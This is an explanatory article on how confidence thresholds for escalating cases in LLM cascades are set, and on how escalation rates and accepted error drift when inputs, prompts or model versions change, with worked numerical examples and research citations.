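# How escalation rates and confidence thresholds drift when deployment inputs change

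## What is an escalation threshold, and how is it set?

An escalation threshold is the confidence level below which an automated system passes a case to a stronger model or to a person instead of answering it. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character rather than guess, and statisticians have studied "classification with a reject option" ever since. Language models gave the idea a new use because their prices differ so much that it is worth keeping easy cases on a cheaper model. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) cites two models from one company whose output prices differed sixtyfold.

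Operators usually choose the threshold using a calibration set, a collection of past cases with known answers, and then leave it fixed while the incoming cases change. The share of cases below the threshold and the error rate among cases above it can then rise or fall even if no one changes the system. How serious this is depends partly on how the operator chose the threshold.

### One case, three tiers

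A cascade is a series of tiers, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, each of which either answers a case or escalates it to the next tier. A model escalates a case when its confidence score, the number it attaches to its own answer, is below the threshold for its tier. Suppose a forum uses a cascade to label comments as acceptable or abusive (the numbers here are invented). The first model labels a comment acceptable with a score of 0.72. Its threshold is 0.90, so the comment goes to a stronger model, which labels it abusive with a score of 0.78. That is below the second model's threshold of 0.85, so a human moderator decides.

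In one day, the cheap model receives 10,000 comments and escalates 2,000, an escalation rate of 20%. The stronger model escalates 500 of those 2,000 to a person, a rate of 25%, so people see only 5% of all comments. The 8,000 comments the cheap model labels itself are its accepted cases, and if 240 of those labels are wrong, its accepted error is 3%. Papers often call accepted error "selective risk" and the accepted share "coverage". Moderators will notice at once if their queue grows from 500 comments to 1,500, but nobody will notice wrong accepted labels rising from 240 to 720 unless someone checks the accepted cases.

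Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a cascade like this and compared several ways of getting a score from a language model. One method asks the model to state the probability that its answer is right. Another asks whether the answer is right and uses the probability the model gives to YES, relative to NO, as its next word. The judge can be the model that wrote the answer or the larger model one tier up, since checking an answer takes far less compute than writing one. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, judging by the larger model gave the better return on cost for school science questions, but no method gave a clear benefit on medical exam questions. The cascade also uses the uncertainty about the score itself to decide when a person takes over, so a case can skip the larger model. Bouchard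 (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, avoids the additional model call by computing scores from the probabilities of the words the model has already generated.

### Calibration and ranking quality

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of answers with a score near 0.8 should be right. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026), which sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gaps between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers.

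Ranking quality, a different property, is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often that bet wins. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

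A score can do perfectly on one of these and terribly on the other. Here are six comments with two invented scores:

| Comment | Score A | Score B | Label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | yes |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | yes |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.50 | yes |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.50 | no |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | no |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.50 | no |

Score A ranks every correct label above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But it is badly calibrated, because it averages 0.965 when only half the labels are correct. A threshold of 0.90 accepts all six comments, including the three with wrong labels, while a threshold of 0.965 accepts only the three with correct labels. Score B is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose among the comments, because any threshold either accepts them all or escalates them all.

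The fault in Score A is easier to repair. An operator can fit a curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies, as Fanconi and van der Schaar did with 100 labelled samples. If the curve always rises, it does not change the order of the cases, so it cannot remove ranking errors, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows.

Real scores rank answers considerably worse than Score A does. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and reports typical AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85. Bouchard measured values of 0.63 to 0.80 for the first tier of his two-model cascades.

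### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that a review costs $c_r$ and that acting on a wrong answer costs $c_e$, while acting on a right one costs nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is correct. Accepting the answer then costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average, and escalating costs $c_r$ whatever the answer was. Escalation is cheaper when

$$c_r < (1-p)\,c_e, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

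If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Accepting an answer that is 95% likely to be right costs 0.5 on average, which is less than the cost of a review, so the system should accept it. At 80%, accepting costs 2 on average, so the case should go to a reviewer. If an error costs only four times as much as a review, the threshold drops to 0.75.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the score is perfectly calibrated. If the score is too high or too low by a constant amount, the effective threshold shifts by that amount. The operator needs validation data to calibrate the score, but not to find the threshold.

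The derivation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they get a fraction $e$ of escalated cases wrong, escalating costs $c_r + e\,c_e$ and the threshold falls to $1 - c_r/c_e - e$. With $c_r = 1$, $c_e = 10$ and a reviewer error rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.85.

### Setting it from a target rate

Organizations often know how many reviews their staff can do in a day but not what each review costs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) gives this as the reason for fixing the escalation rate instead of the cost, and traces both versions of the problem back to Chow. With a fixed rate, the threshold is a quantile of the scores from a sample of past cases, meaning the value with the desired share of cases below it. For an escalation rate of 20% with 1,000 validation cases, that is roughly the 200th lowest score. The cases need no labels because the calculation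 doesn't depend on whether the predictions were correct.

The software released with Ong and colleagues' paper works this way. Its router is a small model that reads a query and sends it to either a weak or a strong language model. Because it chooses before either model has answered, it is related to a cascade but isn't strictly one. The router's score is the predicted probability that the strong model's answer would win a comparison with the weak model's. Queries scoring at or above the threshold go to the strong model, whereas with a confidence score, low-scoring queries are the ones escalated.

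The early documentation for *RouteLLM*, whose code is published by the research group LMSYS, includes a command that computes the threshold from queries to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. The command returns a threshold of 0.1881 for sending 20% of calls to the strong model. LMSYS later changed the example to 50% of calls, for which the threshold is 0.11593. Each threshold marks a position in the ranking of Arena queries and means little as a probability. If the router stayed the same between the two versions, 30% of those queries have scores between 0.116 and 0.188, so a small overall shift in scores would send many more or many fewer queries to the strong model. LMSYS warns users that their own percentages will differ and recommends calibrating on queries that closely resemble the ones they receive.

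RouteLLM is now dated. *RouterArena* (2025), a later benchmark of such systems, reports 47.0% accuracy for it at $0.27 per thousand queries, against 68.1% at $0.54 for the Azure router. The quantile method is still current, and routers still ship with thresholds set on other people's data. For a newer router, NVIDIA recommends a starting threshold of 0.5, calibrated on one coding benchmark, and asks users to measure in production how their own traffic divides (*Stage-Router Routing*).

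Even when the queries are representative, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the quantile. If an operator uses 100 cases to set a threshold for a 20% escalation rate, the actual rate will typically differ from 20% by about 4 percentage points through sampling error alone, since $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100} = 0.04$. With 1,000 cases, the typical difference is a little over 1 point.

### Setting it from a target for accepted error

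The operator may instead want to limit errors, for example so that at most 3% of accepted answers are wrong. To do this, the operator sorts labelled validation cases from most to least confident, calculates the cumulative error rate at each point in the list, and sets the threshold at the lowest score where that rate is still within the target. Suppose that among 1,000 cases the top 600 contain 6 errors (1%), the top 800 contain 24 (3%) and the top 900 contain 54 (6%). The operator would set the threshold at the score of the 800th case and escalate the remaining 20%. With this method, the operator doesn't choose the escalation rate directly, because it follows from the error target.

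A target of 3% limits the average risk across accepted cases, so some individual cases can have a higher risk. The 200 cases between the 600th and the 800th contain 18 errors, or 9%, and the system accepts them because the safer cases ranked above them bring the average down. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) show more generally, in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, that the best cut-off on the risk of an individual case is never below the target for the average and is usually above it.

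When confidence scores don't reliably rank valid answers above wrong ones, meeting such a target means discarding many valid answers. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* finds that lowering the error from 25% to 5% discards 52% of the valid answers. The error on a validation set can also be low by luck. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter procedure from Jung and colleagues, which requires an upper confidence bound on the error to stay within the target.

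Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy has the same form whether the operator fixes a cost, a rate or an accepted error. It accepts cases whose risk is below a cut-off and escalates the rest, deciding at random, if necessary, for cases exactly at the cut-off. Any score that ranks cases by their true risk can implement this policy, provided the cut-off is converted to the score's scale.

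### Thresholds that nobody set

Some systems have no explicit threshold. The operator gives a language model a task and lets it decide whether to act or ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set out to measure the implicit threshold such a model applies.

They tested eight models on recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user preferred. (A fifth set, of ethical dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a check; the models they could test on it escalated most of those cases regardless of what the prompt said.) Each prompt stated how predictable the case was, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, was shown it, and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers varied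 the stated accuracy, over 250 scenarios per condition, and plotted the escalation rate against it. They fitted a straight line and took the accuracy at which it crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
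| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

Values over 100% are extrapolations of the fitted line, and mean that the model still escalated more than half of the cases at the highest accuracies. Some of the curves were not monotonic, so the thresholds are approximate, but the spread between models is too large for that to explain. GPT-5-mini acts when its chance of being right is only slightly above 50%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, requires about 90%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so an operator who swaps models may change the escalation rate drastically, even with the same prompt and cases.

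The researchers also removed the accuracy statement and measured how often each model escalated. They then used the model's earlier curve to find the accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. If the model's threshold is the same with and without the statement, this figure is the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracies ranged from 75% to 80%, and the estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its individual estimates ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

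Telling models the costs helped some more than others. When an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the right threshold is 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in 62.0% of cases without the costs in the prompt and 63.9% with them. It reached 78.8% only when it also reasoned at length before choosing. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the costs alone, and to 87.1% with more reasoning as well. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation brought it to almost 100%, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training. However, the prompt still supplied the accuracy, $p$, and the fine-tuned model could not estimate it well on its own. When the prompt left $p$ out, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

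### Several thresholds at once

A cascade has a threshold at each boundary, and the right value for one depends on the others. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025), every tier except the last has two thresholds, one for passing a case to the next model and one for giving up on it. Raising the first generally reduces errors but requires more computation, while raising the second reduces errors but leaves more cases unanswered. Fanconi and van der Schaar tune all their thresholds together to minimize the sum of the probability of an unescalated error, a weighted cost of computation, and a weighted probability of handing over to a person. Their weight on a hand-over is 0.1, so a hand-over counts a tenth as much as an error, the same ratio as in the example with costs of 1 and 10.

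Bouchard derives a condition that the best set of thresholds must meet. At every boundary, escalating slightly more cases must raise accuracy by the same amount per unit of added cost. If escalating more cases added three correct answers per dollar at the first boundary and only one at the second, the operator could escalate more at the first and less at the second, and get more correct answers for the same money. A search based on this condition came within 0.07 percentage points of the accuracy achieved by trying every combination. In his experiments, two-model cascades beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points, but allowing more models did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

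He also notes that each threshold changes which cases reach the later tiers. Raising the first threshold sends more of the easier cases to the second tier. A change at the first tier therefore changes the inputs to the second, even if nothing outside the system has changed.

### Three kinds of shift, and what each method assumes

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases in the calibration set and those that come up in deployment. Statisticians distinguish three main kinds, all of which can occur on the forum.

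- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input does not. The forum opens a section for teenagers, and comments full of new slang pour in.
- **Label shift:** the mix of right answers changes, while the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before. An organised campaign raises the share of abusive comments from 2% to 20%, though abuse reads the same as ever.
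- **Concept shift:** the right answer for the same input changes. The forum rewrites its rules, and jokes that were acceptable last month now count as abuse.

Label shift also changes the odds for individual cases. Suppose a comment's wording is nine times as common in abusive comments as in acceptable ones. By Bayes' rule, the comment has about an 84% chance of being acceptable when 2% of all comments are abusive, but only a 31% chance when 20% are. A model that still scores it at 84% after that change is far too confident that the comment is acceptable.

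A threshold derived from costs stays right when the mix of cases changes, as long as cases scored 0.9 are still correct 90% of the time and the costs stay the same. The escalation rate then changes, as it should, because more or fewer cases are doubtful, but the formula doesn't account for how many moderators are on duty.

A threshold set from a target escalation rate will keep producing that rate as long as future scores are distributed like the validation scores, whether or not the model's answers are correct. After the forum changes its rules, the same comments get the same scores, so the cheap model still escalates 20% of them. But the new rules change the correct labels for some comments, so the error rate rises among those the model doesn't escalate.

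A threshold set to meet a target error rate among accepted cases assumes more than one derived from costs. Franc and colleagues' formulas show that it depends on the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, so it can fail even when the scores remain calibrated. In the validation set above, the 800 accepted cases included 600 with a 1% error rate and 200 with a 9% error rate, giving an overall rate of 3%. If the next 800 accepted cases include 400 of each, the overall rate rises to 5%, even though the scores are as well calibrated as before and a threshold derived from costs would need no change.

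## Why does the number of escalated cases change when the inputs change?

The escalation rate is the share of a tier's confidence scores that fall below the threshold. Fixing the threshold therefore doesn't fix the rate, which moves whenever the scores do. If $S$ is the score of a randomly chosen case, $t$ is the threshold and $f$ is the density of the scores (how thickly they lie at each point on the scale), the rate is

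$$r(t) = P(S < t) = \int_0^t f(s)\,ds.$$

The correct answers appear nowhere in this formula, so the rate can change while accuracy stays the same, and the reverse.

### How much a small movement of the scores matters

Suppose every score drops by a small amount $\delta$. The cases that used to score between $t$ and $t+\delta$ now fall below the threshold, and no other case changes sides. The new rate is

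$$r_{\text{new}} = P(S < t+\delta) \approx r(t) + f(t)\,\delta,$$

so the rate changes by roughly the density of scores at the threshold times the size of the movement.

In an invented example, two forums each escalate comments that score below 0.90, which is 20% of comments on each forum. On the first, 6% of comments score between 0.90 and 0.92, so if all scores drop by 0.02, the escalation rate rises to 26%. On the second, only 0.4% of comments score in that range, so the same drop raises the rate to 20.4%. The threshold and starting rate are the same on both forums, so an operator needs a histogram of the scores to tell which situation applies.

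Between RouteLLM's two example thresholds the average density is about 4, so a movement of only 0.01 would redirect about 4% of all calls.

Low escalation rates change less in absolute terms but more in proportion. If scores follow a bell curve and all of them drop by a tenth of a standard deviation, a rate of 20% rises to 23%, while a rate of 1% rises to 1.3%. The second increase is only 0.3 percentage points, but it gives reviewers 30% more work.

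When the kind of input stays the same, a threshold keeps the rate close to its target. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies when a language model should abandon a line of reasoning, split its test sets in half at random 20 times per run, set the threshold on one half and measured the rate on the other. The average gap between the target and actual rates was below 1.2 percentage points in every setting, so sampling error alone rarely explains a jump of ten points.

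### Scores that pile up on a few values

When language models state their confidence as a number, they mostly repeat a few values, so their scores don't spread smoothly along the scale as the approximation above assumes. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 on 42% of questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68%.

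A system that escalates GPT-5.2's answers when the stated confidence is below 95 accepts all of the 42% that have a stated confidence of exactly 95. If the operator raises the threshold to 96, the system escalates all of them. No threshold escalates only some of them, and an update that made the model give 94 instead of 95 would have the same effect as raising the threshold. These frequently stated values are also a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it gave 95, and Gemini on 79% of those where it gave 100.

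Token probabilities can also cluster at or near 1. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini, now an old model, returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in one exam benchmark, while Llama 3.1 405B did so on 0.1%. In other cases, the raw scores were so close to 1 that the difference between 0.98 and 0.99 mattered a great deal. Zellinger and Thomson spread out the top of the scale with the formula $\log(1/(1-p))$, which maps 0.98 to 3.9 and 0.99 to 4.6. This helps fit a calibration curve, but it can't separate cases tied at 1.0.

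With ties this large, a detail such as whether the code tests for "below" or "at or below" can decide the outcome. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) describes a test for whether models' confidence is usable. The test at first split each model's scores at their median, and counting ties at the median as low confidence changed the result from 31 of 33 models valid to 28 invalid. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tests a three-tier cascade, notes that ties can make actual escalation rates miss their targets.

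### A harder mix of cases

Now leave the scoring alone and change what comes in. An insurer uses a cascade to decide claims (again with invented numbers). Most claims are easy, such as broken windscreens, and the first model escalates 5% of them. Flood claims are hard, and it escalates 60%. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of claim is. With 10% flood claims it is

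$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 10.5\%.$$

After a wet autumn, flood claims make up 30% of the total:

$$0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 21.5\%.$$

The overall escalation rate has doubled, although the model escalates the same share of each kind of claim as before. Each additional percentage point of flood claims adds 0.55 points to the overall rate, because the model escalates 60% of flood claims and 5% of the other kind. If it escalated both kinds equally often, the mix would not affect the rate.

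The share of cases that crosses a fixed threshold can rise or fall when the inputs change. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold on a signal inside a language model so that 10% of readings on general text would exceed it. The share was 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) took thresholds from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and applied them to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. For two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, the old threshold accepted no ARC questions, so a cascade that used it would have escalated all of them to the next tier.

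### Why drift compounds down the tiers

The insurer's second model receives what the first escalates, and people receive what the second escalates. The share of all cases that reaches people is therefore a product:

$$R = r_1 \times r_2,$$

where $r_2$ is the second tier's rate among the cases it receives. Zellinger and Thomson use the general form of this product, with one factor per tier, to calculate the cost and accuracy of longer cascades.

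Suppose the second model used to pass on 20% of what it received and now passes on 40%. For every 10,000 claims:

| | Ordinary month | Wet autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Flood claims | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| First tier's escalation rate | 10.5% | 21.5% |
| Claims reaching the second tier | 1,050 | 2,150 |
| Second tier's escalation rate | 20% | 40% |
| Claims reaching people | 210 | 860 |

Each tier's rate has roughly doubled, so people receive about four times as many claims. At ten minutes a claim, the work grows from 35 hours to 143. With three automated tiers, a 50% rise in each rate would multiply the human workload by 3.4.

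The second tier's escalation rate tends to rise along with the first tier's because the first tier passes on its low-confidence cases rather than a random sample. Zellinger and Thomson call this adverse selection, and it means the large model makes more errors on the cases it receives than it would on the full traffic. Cases that get low confidence from one model are also likely to get low confidence from the next. On the exam benchmark, the rank correlation between a smaller Llama model's confidence and that of the 405-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.21 to 0.57, and it was higher for models closer in size.

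In the insurer's case, flood claims made up 57% of what reached the second tier in an ordinary month (600 of 1,050) and 84% in the wet autumn (1,800 of 2,150). That change in mix can't explain the whole increase in the escalation rate. If all 210 claims that reached people in an ordinary month had been flood claims, the second model would have been escalating 35% of the flood claims it received. At that rate, it would have escalated 630 flood claims in the autumn, or 29% of the 2,150, but the actual rate was 40%. The autumn's flood claims must therefore also have been harder for the second model than the earlier ones, perhaps because they involved a kind of damage it had rarely processed.

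Computing costs also rise when more cases are escalated. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) gives the expected cost per case of a two-tier cascade as $c_1 + c_2 r_1$, where $c_1$ is the cost of the cheap model, which runs on every case, $c_2$ is the cost of the expensive model, and $r_1$ is the share of cases escalated to it. In the paper's example, the cheap model costs 1 and the expensive one 2.7. With 20% escalation, the average cost is 1.54, which is 43% less than sending everything straight to the expensive model. If escalation doubled to 40%, the average cost would be 2.08 and the saving would fall to 23%. Above 63%, the cascade would cost more than using the expensive model alone.

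### The same cases with different scores

The same case can also get a different score because something in the system has changed, unlike in the flood example, where the inputs changed but the scoring did not. For example, a different camera or scanner produces different data from the same scene. A software upgrade on mammography machines changed the scores from a breast-screening system in this way. For language models, new model versions and new prompts are more common causes.

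*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests the effect of a new model version while keeping the prompts fixed. It studies guardrail probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag prompts that look harmful. These probes flag high scores, whereas escalation is triggered by low confidence scores, but in both cases the rate changes when scores shift across a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold. In 10 of 18 tests, covering 16 public updates, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

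The probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in those 18 tests, so it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. Both groups' scores had moved together past a fixed threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to produce the largest rise. Shire and Kim estimated the new rate using only the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. Their estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 90% of 63 preregistered tests, and in 77% of the 22 where the rate had changed substantially.

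Not every update leaves the ranking alone. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three things that can change:

- **Origin:** all scores move up or down and keep their order. Qwen 3.6 scored the proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, which was mainly a change of this kind. For a threshold that had put 20% of proposals below it, a rise of that size on a bell curve would leave 12%.
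- **Order:** some cases swap places, so no new threshold can restore the old decisions.
- **Resolution:** the scores bunch together. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed from the previous version.

The Mistral model still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal. It failed only at turning the justification into a number, so an operator who read a sample of its explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. On code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad.

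Model updates don't push scores in a predictable direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays and found that severity changed in all five comparisons, with no consistent direction even within one model family. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) studied systems that decide when to offer a user a hint, and reports that the threshold giving 2% false alarms differed more than threefold across six candidate models.

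A new prompt can change confidence scores even when the model and its answers stay the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and calculated the probability each model gave to its own answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. With a threshold of 0.5, this change of prompt could turn a system that escalates most cases into one that accepts most of them. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction, and little came from where the answer started.

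The ranking also changed, and in this case it improved, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion.

A change in the first tier's score scale affects later tiers differently from a change in the mix of cases. Suppose the insurer's claims are the same as in an ordinary month, but a new prompt lowers the first model's scores, so that it escalates 2,150 claims instead of 1,050. The first model used to accept the extra 1,100 claims, and most of them are easy for the second model. If the second model escalates 5% of them, people receive 210 + 55 = 265 claims, and the second tier's escalation rate falls to 12%. In the wet autumn, the first tier also escalated 21.5% of claims, but people received 860. The second tier no longer limits the increase in this way if the same prompt change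 also lowers the second model's scores.

### What a constant bias does

The simplest change of scale adds the same amount to every score. Suppose a model's confidence used to be exactly right and is now 0.05 too high, so that its score is $p + 0.05$, where $p$ is the true probability of a correct answer. With a threshold of 0.90 it escalates when

$$p + 0.05 < 0.90, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 0.85.$$

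When scores are 0.05 too high, a system with its threshold still set to 0.90 behaves like a calibrated one with a threshold of 0.85. It accepts cases with a true probability between 0.85 and 0.90, which it should have escalated. If the scores were 0.05 too low, the effective threshold would be 0.95, and people would receive cases that the model could safely have decided.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. How fast it rises depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. Suppose a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, which makes 0.90 the right threshold. Suppose also that 400 of every 10,000 cases have true probabilities spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.90. The overconfident system skips those 400 reviews and saves 400. On average, 12.5% of those cases are wrong, so it makes 50 more errors, which cost 500 and leave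 a net loss of 100.

If the bias were 0.10 and the density were the same down to 0.80, the system would skip 800 reviews and make 120 more errors, for a net loss of 400. Doubling the bias doubles the change in the number of escalated cases but quadruples the avoidable loss. A small bias therefore causes little avoidable loss, even where it visibly changes the escalation rate.

In practice, a model's confidence bias is rarely the same for every type of case. GPT-5-mini, for example, was underconfident on loans and overconfident on toxic comments. If a model like this received more comments and fewer loans, its average confidence would become too high even though the model hadn't changed. A change in the mix of cases can therefore look just like a change in the score scale.

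### When a changed rate is right and a steady one wrong

A rise in the escalation rate is welcome only if the scores still measure uncertainty correctly. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that, in medical prediction, this depends on what has changed. A perfectly calibrated model that predicts future heart attacks from age and cholesterol stays calibrated under covariate shift, such as a move to a clinic where patients are older but age and cholesterol carry the same risk.

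Label shift occurs when a model that diagnoses a current heart attack from chest pain moves from a general practice to a cardiac unit, where heart attacks are more common. The model's probabilities are then too low, but it ranks patients as well as before. Van Amsterdam confirmed both patterns in a simulation. His check on published heart-disease models supports the theory less directly, because he measured ranking quality and only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnosis.

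The escalation rate and the model's calibration can change separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a constructed example from content moderation, in which a new wave of adversarial posts raises the share of unsafe content to 35%. Because the model's predictions don't change, the escalation rate stays the same, but each predicted probability now understates the chance that a post is unsafe.

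| | Calibration intact | Calibration broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate unchanged** | New cases resemble the old ones. A threshold set on half of a test set gives nearly the same rate on the other half (*Knowing When to Quit*). | More posts are unsafe, but the model scores them as before (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*). |
| **Rate changed** | More flood claims arrive, and the insurer's model correctly gives them low scores. The rate rises from 10.5% to 21.5%. | A new prompt raises the average score of the same answers from 0.149 to 0.732 (Kim and Kang). |

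If the insurer lowered its threshold during the wet autumn to bring the escalation rate back to 10.5%, 1,100 more claims in every 10,000 would be left to the first model, even though its low confidence in all of them is justified. The insurer might still do this if it had too few staff, but it would be accepting more errors to shorten the queue.

A higher escalation rate is worthwhile only if the next tier does better on the additional cases. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that the best rule escalates a case when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than a penalty for using the second model. A threshold on the first model's confidence leaves out the second model's chance of being right. The researchers trained two image classifiers on data in which some categories were rare, then tested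 them on data in which all categories were equally common. The larger model coped better with the rare categories. As the difference between training and test data grew, a rule trained to predict where the second model would do better increasingly outperformed the confidence threshold. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) still describes confidence-based cascades under distribution shift as largely unexplored. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, accuracy on three kinds of hallucination peaked when the first tier escalated 20% to 30% of cases, but on another kind every escalation rate above zero made the results worse.

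The escalation rate can also stay steady because two changes cancel out. Suppose flood claims rise to 30% of all claims just as the insurer installs a new version of its first model. The new version is overconfident about floods and escalates only 700 of the 3,000 flood claims. It also escalates 350 easy claims, for a total of 1,050 in 10,000, or 10.5%. That is the same rate as in an ordinary month, but the new version has accepted 1,100 flood claims that the old one would have escalated.

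## Do models become less confident on inputs they handle badly?

Models usually become less confident on inputs they handle badly, but not by enough. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs tends to fall faster than confidence, so a system with a fixed threshold escalates only some of the new errors. In at least one experiment, the escalation rate fell along with accuracy.

### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

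A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two possible answers, confidence depends only on the gap $d$ between their logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

In a two-class model, a gap of 1 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Confidence is low only when the gap is small, and ordinary training does nothing to make the gap small for inputs unlike the training data.

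Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, the gap between logits almost always grows with distance from the training data. These networks use a simple unit called a ReLU, which replaces negative signals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their logits are therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the logits are a linear function of the input within each one. An input scaled up by a growing factor $\alpha$ eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there on the gap is $\alpha v + b$ for some fixed $v$ and $b$. If $v = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, scaling by 2 gives a gap of 1 and a confidence of 73%, while scaling by 20 gives a gap of 10 and a confidence of 99.995%.

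The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that images cannot produce arbitrarily high confidence this way, because pixels have a maximum brightness. The theorem also does not apply directly to language models, which read words from a fixed vocabulary and rescale their activations between layers. But the theorem does show that a high softmax probability is not evidence that the input is familiar.

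Confidence can also be wrong on ordinary inputs because they are harder. If confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, it falls less than accuracy does when questions get harder. This produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found it in 11 language models. They gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already passed, and asked it to guess the age at which the person would die. The model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers took the correct probability from official US life tables.

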